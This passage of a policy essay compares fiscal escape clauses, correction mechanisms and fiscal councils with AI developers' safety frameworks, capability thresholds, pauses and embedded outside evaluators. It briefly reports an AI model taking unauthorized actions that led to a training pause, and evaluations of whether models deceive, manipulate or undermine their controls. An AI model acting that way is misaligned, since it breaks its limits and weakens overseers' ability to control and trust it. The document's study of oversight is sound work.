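The reasoning behind this is sound, within limits. Suppose a rival has released a model that can help with a biological weapon and has almost no safeguards, which creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. If a second company releases an equally dangerous model, most attackers gain nothing, because they could already use the first. The total risk might rise to 1.1%, so the second model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, although it would have created a 1% risk on its own. If the second company held back, it would give up a lot of money for a small gain in safety, and it might also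 lose the chance to do safety research on advanced models.

But if five companies reason this way, their estimates add up to less than the total risk. Suppose the first model creates a risk of 1% and each of the other four adds 0.1 points, for a total of 1.4%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. Those five reductions add up to 0.5 points, but withdrawing all five models would remove the entire 1.4%, including 0.9 points that no company counts as its own.

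Anthropic's rule partly addresses this problem. The company promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small, so legislators would at least hear about the 1.4%. The rule does not require Anthropic to do anything about the other companies' share except report its efforts to persuade people.

### Scoring the clauses

The scores below are this comparison's own judgements.

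| Clause | Trigger outside its control | Confirmed by someone who does not benefit | Time limit | Reporting | Path back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general clause, 2020–2023 | Yes, a severe downturn | Partly; the Commission proposed it, but the governments it helped agreed to it | No | Yes, governments still submitted their budgets | Partly; the usual rules resumed, but on no fixed date |
| EU national clause for defence | Partly; the war is, but the spending is a choice | Partly; the Commission assesses requests, but most ministers who vote have their own clause | Yes, 2028, except for late deliveries | Yes | Partly; the next spending plan has to make up the difference |
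| OpenAI | Yes, a rival's release | No | No | Partly; it must announce the change and share evidence that it is still the safer of the two | No |
| Google DeepMind | Partly; it depends on others but has no specific trigger | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, competitor scenarios | Partly; they depend on rivals, as judged by Anthropic | No | No | Partly, through Risk Reports | Partly; a promise applies again if the evidence changes |
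| Anthropic, marginal risk | Partly; it depends on the industry's risk, as judged by Anthropic | Partly; the board and Trust must approve if it plays a major role | Partly; each new Risk Report has to make the case again | Yes | No |

The developers' escape clauses are strongest on the trigger, because no developer controls what a rival releases, and weakest on confirmation. A statistical agency can measure a recession, but a developer usually knows little about a competitor's safeguards and stands to gain from concluding that they are weak. Anthropic's Trust is somewhat independent of the company's managers, but it is still part of the company's governance.

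Anthropic's marginal-risk rule comes closest to having a time limit. Because the company publishes Risk Reports regularly, its argument for using the rule has to hold up under repeated review. OpenAI could easily copy this by making any reduction in its safeguards expire after six months unless it published a new justification.

### How one clause can trigger another

There is a good case for clauses like these. A company can protect the public better by keeping a looser promise than by breaking a strict one. A written clause also obliges the company to explain itself, whereas it could say less if it simply rewrote its framework.

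The main danger is that when one company invokes its escape clause, another can use that as a reason to invoke its own. Something similar happened in 2020, when the EU's general escape clause automatically activated national ones in France, Italy and Portugal. But the EU was responding to a pandemic everyone could see, whereas a single company's decision could be enough to start the process among AI developers.

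In a made-up example, three developers have equally capable models, and each promises safeguards that block 95% of attempts at serious misuse. Company A has 20% of users, and B and C have 40% each. Users make 1,000 such attempts a year, split among the companies in the same proportions, so 50 succeed. Company B may lower its safeguards if any rival's are weak. Company C may do so only if companies with more than half of all users have weak safeguards. Both must stay more protective than the rivals they cite as justification.

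| Step | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep their promises | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50 |
| A cuts its safeguards to save money | 60% | 95% | 95% | 120 |
| B cites A | 60% | 70% | 95% | 220 |
| C cites A and B, which have 60% of users | 60% | 70% | 75% | 300 |

Company A broke its promise, but it caused only 70 of the 250 extra successes. Companies B and C caused the other 180 while following their frameworks. Company C's escape clause was stricter than B's, and A's behaviour alone would never have triggered it.

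The result depends heavily on what attackers do. If they all switch to whichever model is easiest to misuse, 400 of the 1,000 attempts succeed as soon as A cuts its safeguards. The number stays at 400 when B and C follow, because nobody is attacking their models. Defenders of competitor clauses have something like this in mind. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would allow B and C to follow in this case but not in the first case. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between, and B would be estimating their behaviour while it wanted to save money.

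Suppose A restores its safeguards to 95%. Companies B and C no longer have their original excuse, but their clauses have no time limit, so they leave their safeguards at 70% and 75%. If all attackers switch to B, 300 attempts succeed, six times as many as before the chain began.

A time limit would undo this. When C's clause came up for renewal, C could cite only B, which has just 40% of users, so C would have to return to 95%. B would then have no rival with weak safeguards to cite at its next renewal, and it would have to return to 95% too.

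The chain could also start by mistake. If B and C both wrongly believe that A has weak safeguards, B may lower its own and C may follow, even though A never broke its promise. If attackers were spread evenly, 230 attempts would then succeed, and no company would think it had started the race. The easiest way to prevent this is to have an outsider check A's safeguards before B relies on its escape clause.

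## What must happen when a threshold is crossed

A correction mechanism fixes in advance the steps a government takes when it nears or crosses its fiscal limit. Without one, a government can admit that its deficit is too high and still argue for years about how fast to reduce it and whose budget to cut. Most countries with fiscal rules have no such mechanism, according to Acalin and colleagues, and mechanisms are even rarer among emerging and developing economies.

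A frontier safety framework should contain something similar, since a capability threshold matters only because of what the developer must do on reaching it. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that thresholds had been met or that they could not rule this out, so there is some evidence of what followed.

### Trigger, deadline, size and measures

A correction can start after a breach or before one. Spain and Ecuador require action when the public finances come close to the limit. The Czech Republic has several debt thresholds, and each requires a larger adjustment than the last.

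The case for starting early is mostly arithmetic. Debt keeps rising while statisticians collect the figures and while the government's measures take effect, so the trigger has to sit some way below the limit:

distance below the limit = yearly rise in debt × (years to notice + years to correct)

If debt rises by 2% of GDP a year, and it takes a year for the figures to arrive and another year and a half to make the correction, the trigger should be 5 points below the limit. A government that waits until debt reaches a limit of 60% of GDP will see it peak at about 65%. Similarly, if an AI developer needs three months to recognise a capability and six to build the safeguards, it has to act on a forecast made nine months ahead.

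Finland and Spain require corrective action within one and a half to two years, and Grenada sometimes allows three. Rules also differ on how much the government has to correct. Some require it only to get back under the limit, while those in Germany, Grenada, Jamaica and Switzerland also make it compensate for past overshoots.

Few fiscal rules specify which spending cuts or tax rises must follow a breach. Many only require the government to present a plan to parliament, which leaves the hardest decision until later.

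### Switzerland's running account

Since 2003 Switzerland's federal government has had a spending limit that depends on its revenue, adjusted for the state of the economy. Each year it compares its spending with the limit and enters the difference in an account that holds no money and only keeps a running total.

If the shortfall in the account passes 6% of yearly spending, the government has to eliminate the part above 6% over the next three annual budgets. In a made-up example, it spends 100 billion francs every year while the limit moves around:

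| Year | Limit (billion francs) | Spending (billion francs) | Difference | Balance of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 2 over | −2 |
| 2 | 97 | 100 | 3 over | −5 |
| 3 | 101 | 100 | 1 under | −4 |
| 4 | 96 | 100 | 4 over | −8 |

After the fourth year the shortfall is 8% of spending, so the government must eliminate 2 billion francs of it within three budgets. If it spreads this evenly, it must spend about 0.67 billion less than the normal limit in each budget. A limit of 100 billion in year 5 would become about 99.3 billion. The government must also eliminate the other 6 billion eventually, but there is no fixed date for this.

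Under an ordinary yearly limit, year 5 would start fresh and the extra 8 billion would stay in the debt. The Swiss account stops a government from overspending slightly every year but doesn't force an emergency cut over a small forecasting error.

Developers could keep a similar account of overdue safety work, such as late reports, postponed tests and known gaps in their safeguards, and hold back new releases once the backlog reached a stated size. When Anthropic finished its tests three days late in 2024, it responded by lengthening the interval between tests. With such an account, the three days would have been carried forward as part of the backlog.

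Compensating later for a breach wouldn't work for exposure to danger, because a developer that runs a dangerous model for a month without safeguards can't undo that by being unusually careful the next month.

### Slovakia's steps

Slovakia put its debt limit into a constitutional act in 2011. Instead of one threshold it has five, and the consequences get more severe as debt rises. These were the original levels:

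| Debt, share of GDP | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 50% | The finance minister explains the debt to parliament and proposes how to reduce it |
| 53% | The government presents a plan, and a public pay freeze begins |
| 55% | Further spending cuts |
| 57% | The government submits a balanced budget for the following year |
| 60% | The government asks parliament for a vote of confidence |

Slovakia's debt rule is the closest fiscal match to a capability threshold. A Slovak government with debt of 54% of GDP breaks the law only if it fails to do what the law requires at that level.

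The steps have not kept Slovakia's debt down. The act lowers all five thresholds by one percentage point a year from 2018 to 2027, so by 2024 the highest was 53% of GDP, while debt was about 59%. A new government is exempt from the most severe steps for its first 24 months, a long time in a country that changes governments often. Debt might have been even higher without the act.

Anthropic's research threshold has no such steps, though the company writes in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder requirements.

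### What lenders thought of these rules

Acalin and colleagues studied six countries whose rules require tighter budgets once debt passes a stated level: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Slovak Republic. They asked whether such rules lower a country's spread, the extra interest it pays compared with a very safe borrower.

The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each country, they combined other countries into a weighted average whose spread had behaved similarly before the rule, then compared the country with that average after the rule's approval. Spreads were about 10% lower after six months, or 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points), and more than 25% lower after a year, or about 75 basis points. A government that borrows €10 billion at 0.75 percentage points less saves €75 million a year in interest.

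As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the comparison countries had adopted a rule on the same dates. They also found a fall in spreads using other statistical methods. But six countries is a small sample, and a government that adopts a strict debt rule may be making other reforms too. Lenders could be responding to a new finance minister or a recovering economy rather than the rule.

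The study also measures what lenders expected soon after approval, not what governments did when debt reached the threshold. It is decent evidence that a detailed promise is more believable than a vague one. It is much weaker evidence on whether governments keep such promises when they become painful, and one of the six countries is a poor example of keeping them.

### Poland moves the pensions

Poland's constitution limits public debt to 60% of GDP, and its budget law added warning thresholds at 50% and 55%. When debt was above 50%, the government could not plan a larger deficit relative to revenue than the year before. Above 55%, it had to nearly balance its budget and freeze public pay.

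Poland's debt was already over 50% of GDP in 2013 when a slowdown cut tax receipts. In July parliament suspended the lower threshold, which let the government raise that year's planned deficit by about 16 billion zloty. In February 2014 the government took over roughly half the assets of the country's private pension funds, worth about 153 billion zloty. Most of these assets were government bonds, which it cancelled, reducing recorded debt by about 8% of GDP.

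The state also took on the duty to pay the pensions that those bonds would have financed. Public debt includes bonds held by pension funds but not promises of future pensions, so the accounts improved far more than the government's real position. To its credit, the government then lowered the debt thresholds in its new spending rule by seven points, to 43% and 48%, which removed most of the room it had gained below them.

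There was a good case for suspending the threshold, since large cuts during a slowdown could have made it worse. Debt is most likely to cross a threshold when GDP and tax receipts are weak, so an automatic correction tends to arrive at a bad time. Acalin and colleagues warn that overly tight corrections can push governments into moving spending outside the budget. They recommend only a few thresholds, partly to limit opportunities for evasion.

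AI thresholds involve the same trade-off. Developers will be tempted to evade a threshold if crossing it means shutting down a valuable model, but a threshold that only requires a report does little to protect the public.

### Safeguards that developers switched on

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, before it had established whether the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. Its policy allowed it to apply the stricter standard while it was unsure.

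Because of the decision, Anthropic began using classifiers to screen conversations with Opus 4 for a narrow range of dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear material. To protect the model's weights, it also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Because the weights are a large file, a thief who got in would need a long time to copy them, which would give the company more chance of noticing. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed on the older standard.

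OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It therefore added monitoring of conversations, stricter refusals, and penalties for accounts that tried to misuse the model. It treated its main GPT-5 reasoning model the same way in August.

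In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, became the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model and set up a programme to give verified security professionals fuller access. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted the classification but argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, which OpenAI had left out. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

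These corrections had one advantage over fiscal ones, which is that developers had a commercial reason to finish them. Slovakia's government keeps spending while it prepares its savings plan, but a developer that has promised safeguards before release cannot sell the model until they are ready. The same commercial pressure also gives the developer a reason to declare the safeguards ready before they are.

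That advantage largely disappears if the danger comes from using a model inside the company, as it does with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. By the time the company decides that its models have met the threshold, its researchers may have been using them for months, and no launch date forces anyone to stop.

### The research threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic had already held back some work that summer. On 1 September Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported a pause that followed a safety failure. The pauses and delays that the company announced in November had a different background, because it was selling shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared successive versions of that document:

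- **26 October.** The first version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** An amended version admitted that this had already occurred in the past. It also said that the company "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold.
- **9 November.** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document describing that model's tests, said that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.
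- **10 November.** A second amendment said that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The last two statements can both be true, because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about the company's progress. Under the policy, whose wording Anthropic had changed in July, the threshold can be met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation.

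Letting expectations count makes sense for the same reason that a debt trigger should sit below the debt limit. A developer that waits for proof will start its correction late. Anthropic's prospectus described much of the evidence as coming from "lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research that caused the doubling is already finished.

But an expectation is also harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. He found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages, so a reader who followed its safety publications but not its securities filings could easily have missed it.

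### What the policy required

Anthropic's policy provides for three responses to meeting the threshold, some much more binding than others. Meeting it did not oblige the company to pause.

The first is a list of what Anthropic says it "will" do. It will attempt ambitious projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models. It will assess its models' tendencies systematically, and improve its internal testers until they find more ways round the safeguards than outsiders in its bounty programme do. It will also report on all this and have an outsider review the reports. These are substantial measures, but the list has no deadlines. The detailed goals go in a separate roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments",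 though it promises to grade its progress in public.

Its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, are much more demanding. At this level, a developer's strong argument for safety should cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and attackers backed by leading states.

The third response, Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead, probably did not apply in November. Amodei wrote at the end of the month that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Without clear evidence that it had such a lead, the company was free to continue.

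Some of the policy's duties do have deadlines. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research, or from misaligned behaviour, than any it has already analysed publicly. The determination of 10 November did not by itself start this 30-day period, because it was based on future models. If it had been of the kind that does, the analysis would have been due by 10 December.

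The same gap affects other parts of the policy. Several promises apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the research threshold. In November, Anthropic had crossed that threshold but had not named a model that did so. The promise to delay is less affected because it covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the company must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model. A threshold that a trend can cross needs consequences that do not depend on identifying a particular model. Slovakia's rule avoids this problem because it applies when debt passes 53%, regardless of which loan pushed it there.

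### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November Amodei published an essay describing what he called "voluntary and unilateral" actions. Four of them delayed something:

| What Anthropic delayed | How long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers that catch misuse improve, with no date given |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While testing continued and Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and controls |
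| Pretraining, the first large stage of training, of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Anthropic had already paused general releases when it announced the six-week delay. Lotz and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, report that the delay applies to pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused" general releases because its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. In that passage, the release pause depends on the classifiers, but Johnson's headline and own account describe the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

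Customers kept access to existing models. Rojas notes that the pretraining delay did not affect Anthropic's current models, and Eadicicco describes the release pause as covering new advanced models. So Anthropic had not stopped AI development. Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may matter more than the six-week delay, which achieves little if nobody uses the time. The fiscal equivalent would be a finance ministry hiring tax inspectors as well as promising a smaller deficit.

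Amodei said that the pretraining delay was proactive and not a response to an incident. Pretraining has a provisional date, which he said he would push back if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The release pause lacks the parts that make a correction mechanism checkable. Anthropic judged its classifiers inadequate and will also decide when they are good enough. It could have set a specific condition, such as resuming releases once outside testers had tried for 200 hours and failed to get round the classifiers.

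### How much restraint it was

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but the developer may lose less than that because its engineers can keep improving existing models during the delay.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news, but it counts a little against the assumption that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

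The announcement also went further than Zvi Mowshowitz had expected. On 28 October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he read the first version of the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not pace its development alone, apart from accepting embedded outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic was delaying models alone. That makes his reading look too pessimistic about the company's conduct, though not about its obligations, since Anthropic was not required to delay any of these models.

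*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei argues that a leading developer can raise others to its own standard. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but says that a company racing to build superintelligence also draws others into the race, which does more harm than good if the standard they copy is too low. He agrees that careful work by developers makes AI safer and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts whether care and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones.

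Other critics had spoken before the essay appeared. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Neither a six-week delay to pretraining nor a 14-day wait would satisfy that demand.

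The 14 days are also short compared with the legally required wait that Amodei proposes, which is perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's trial is about a sixth to a quarter as long. He could fairly answer that a rule for everyone can be stricter than one that a single company follows while its rivals don't wait. Even so, a two-week trial will show little about whether a company can tolerate a three-month wait.

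### A mechanism with more steps

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed a fuller design. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research and development. Other developers would learn of the result and pause their own related work. Work would resume only after the capabilities had been analysed, precautions put in place and stated safety thresholds met. One company's bad result would therefore make its rivals more careful, whereas under a competitor-based escape clause it can release them from their promises.

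Amodei now favours something similar through legislation. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause in training is warranted, and that he prefers such pauses to limits on computing power because they reward developers for building safer technology. Both proposals would bind all competitors, so each would lose less by waiting. But a single trigger for a full pause would recreate Poland's problem, since everyone involved would have a strong reason to argue that the trigger had not been met.

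Slovakia's steps suggest a way to reduce that pressure. A made-up version for the research threshold could look like this:

| Rate of progress compared with the baseline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Publish its estimate and the evidence within 30 days |
| 1.75 times | Wait 14 days before using a new model in research, and give an outside reviewer the full figures |
| 2 times | Wait 60 days, and complete its logging of AI development before expanding internal use |
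| 2.5 times | Stop training more capable models until the reviewer accepts its argument for safety |

At METR's estimate of 1.97, these steps would already require a developer to publish, wait and answer to a reviewer. A small error in the estimate would change the wait from 14 days to 60.

The figures would still be uncertain, and a developer nearing the last step could still seek an exemption like the one Slovak governments have had for their first two years in office. But it would at least have to ask when outsiders could see from several months of published estimates how close it was.

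## Independent monitors: fiscal councils and outside evaluators

A developer that must slow down once its research reaches twice its normal pace will be tempted to calculate that it has reached only 1.9 times that pace, so someone without that temptation has to check the figure. Fiscal councils do this in public finance. AI developers rely on outside evaluators, some of whom have worked inside the companies since the autumn of 2026.

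### What fiscal councils can and cannot do

Most councils check whether the government's forecasts are realistic and whether its plans fit its fiscal rules. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecast itself, so a chancellor can't balance the budget on paper by assuming faster growth. Other councils estimate what policies would cost. The Congressional Budget Office does this for bills in the United States, and the Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, does it for the election manifestos of parties that ask.

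Very few fiscal councils can block a budget. A council that expects a deficit of 4% of GDP under a 3% limit can publish its forecast and explain it to parliament, but parliament can still pass the budget unchanged.

A warning can matter anyway, because voters who see a large deficit can't easily tell whether ministers were careless or unlucky. If a government forecasts a deficit of 3% and ends the year with 4.5%, it will probably blame the economy. That excuse is weaker if the council said before the vote that the forecast assumed implausibly high growth.

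Acalin and colleagues find that many fiscal councils, particularly in emerging and developing economies, do not publish reports regularly or explain their assessments well to the public. Councils that do publish often leave out any assessment of forecasts or debt risks. Some also face budget shortfalls or political interference.

### Having a council and having a strong one

In 2014 Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda used the IMF's first dataset on fiscal councils, covering 29 councils, to test whether countries with a council had healthier budgets. Having a council made no clear difference by itself. Budgets were stronger where the council was legally independent of politicians, worked on forecasts, monitored the fiscal rules and was often in the media.

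In 2019, Roel Beetsma, Debrun and five co-authors looked at different outcomes, using data on 39 councils. They found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules, but they called the evidence tentative because many of the councils were only a few years old. The two studies are compatible if councils improve forecasts more easily than budgets, which could be because a finance ministry can correct a forecast without cutting spending.

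The IMF's 2025 estimates cover 140 economies from 2000 to 2023. Acalin and colleagues scored the strength of each country's rules and council, then estimated the effect of moving from the bottom quarter of the scores to the top quarter. With stronger rules or a stronger council, the gap between the actual result and the forecast made a year earlier was smaller by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP for the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) and by 0.6 to 2 points for debt. In an economy of €500 billion, the reduction in the deficit gap equals €1 billion to €2 billion a year.

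Across 64 economies, a stronger fiscal council was associated with a smaller deviation from the debt limit. The difference was 1.5% of the country's average debt ratio, compared with 6% for a stronger debt rule. For a country whose debt averages 60% of GDP, that is 0.9 points of GDP for the council and 3.6 for the rule. Both are small for a country 25 points over its ceiling.

Some of these estimates may also be weaker than the word "robust" suggests. The study calls a factor "robust" if its estimate is larger than its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance. If a factor had no effect, its estimate would still be that large about a third of the time. Economists usually want that probability to be no more than one in twenty.

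None of this shows that councils cause better budgets, since a government that means to keep its rules is also more likely to create a strong council. Since 2013 EU law has required euro-area countries to have independent bodies monitor their rules, so some governments got a council they might not have chosen. But the requirement came with tighter rules during a debt crisis, when governments were cutting their deficits anyway. No study isolates the effect of councils as well as the comparison of Italian towns on either side of a population cut-off does for fiscal rules.

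Acalin and colleagues also compared party manifestos from 1990–2009 with those from 2010–2022. Calls for smaller deficits or spending limits became less common in countries without fiscal rules or councils. The trend was more favourable to such calls where rules or councils were strong, by about 0.7 percentage points of manifesto content. This could mean that councils influence political debate, or that countries whose voters dislike deficits build stronger councils.

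### Hungary's council loses its staff

Hungary created a fiscal council by law in 2008, the year it needed rescue loans. George Kopits, a former IMF economist, led the council, which had its own analysts. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, and that autumn the council criticised the new government's budget plans for 2011. Before the end of the year, parliament voted to take away the council's staff and nearly all its money.

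The government kept the council but replaced its members with the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair appointed by the country's president. The constitution that took effect in 2012 gave the new council the power to veto a budget that breaks the debt rule, a power almost no other fiscal council has. But the council now depended on other institutions for its analysis, and within a few years all three members owed their posts to the governing party or to a president its majority had elected.

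The old council, which had analysts but no veto, had caused the government more trouble than the new one, which had a veto but no analysts of its own. Although everyone could see what had happened, the governing party won the next election with another two-thirds majority. Few voters choose a party based on how it treats a fiscal council.

### Britain's mini-budget without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Britain's new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year. The OBR had given him a draft forecast on his first day in office and offered to update it in time for the announcement. He did not ask it to, so investors heard about the tax cuts without an official estimate of their effect on the public finances.

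The pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point in under a week, until the Bank of England began buying them. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after his announcement, his successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation.

It is hard to say how much of this the missing forecast caused. The tax cuts were large, Kwarteng had hinted at more, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly pushed prices down further. Publishing a gloomy OBR forecast might also have frightened investors. But the government evidently thought the omission had hurt it, because it soon brought the next forecast forward.

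A later government closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before it announces permanent measures that cost at least 1% of GDP, about £30 billion a year. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce an assessment anyway. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, and the OBR still can't stop a tax cut.

### Conditions of independence

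Acalin and colleagues recommend that a council should have a clear mandate with the resources to carry it out, a protected budget, timely access to information and direct contact with the media. The Hungarian and British cases suggest much the same conditions, plus a few more:

- **Secure funding.** The government should not be able to cut the council's budget in the year after a critical report. Some countries commit the money several years ahead.
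- **Protected appointments.** Members need fixed terms, and ministers should not be able to dismiss them over their findings.
- **Access to data.** In 2012 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer went to court because departments would not hand over the details of their spending cuts.
- **Freedom to publish.** The council decides what its reports contain and when they appear, including reports the government did not request.
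- **A duty to respond.** Governments in the EU are supposed to "comply or explain", so they must either follow a council's assessment or give public reasons for rejecting it.

A weakness in one of these conditions undermines the others. In a made-up example, there is a 30% chance that a developer has broken a safety commitment, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. The public hears about a breach only if the evaluator sees the evidence, is willing to call it a breach and is free to publish.

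| Evaluator | Sees the evidence | Calls it a breach | Can publish | Chance the public hears of a breach | Chance of a breach if the public hears of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0% | 30% |
| Strong in all three respects | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 10% |
| Sees half as much | 45% | 90% | 90% | 36% | 21% |
| Sees half as much and is lenient | 45% | 45% | 90% | 18% | 26% |

If the strong evaluator reports no breach, that is good evidence that there was none. A clean report from the last evaluator lowers the chance of a breach only from 30% to 26%, yet the developer may still advertise that it passed an independent review.

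### Access inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Someone who only tests a finished model can't do most of this.

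Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for a little over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. No outsider could have made the same estimate from published information.

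OpenAI set out its arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models), and their tasks and terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look for this during training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

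This looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised, as NPR points out in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he thinks the four assessors are credible and is glad OpenAI chose them voluntarily. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, but hopes the pilot will lead to it.

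Six weeks spent on one narrow question may teach an assessor more than a year of unfocused access to a company. But an assessor with an agreed scope may not be free to pursue evidence outside it. When a short project ends, the assessor must also negotiate the next one with a company it may have just criticised. Fiscal councils are permanent partly so that they don't have to renegotiate their work in this way.

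### Who pays and who chooses

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not pay METR for its assessment but gave it free use of the company's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR has also received access and tokens from several other developers. It therefore has no fee to lose, but it would have little to evaluate if the companies ended its access.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client,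 but the managers whose careers depend on the partnership might worry more about losing it.

METR, which has fewer financial conflicts of interest than Accenture, had two and a half people on its assessment of Anthropic. Accenture could afford to assign hundreds of people to a similar assessment, but it has a commercial relationship with Anthropic.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

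He was writing in mid-September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's research. Those findings were critical enough to count against the fear that friendship has made METR lenient, but they don't resolve his concern that a company can revoke an evaluator's access. A company can do this more easily than Orbán could remove the Hungarian council's analysts, which required a vote in parliament.

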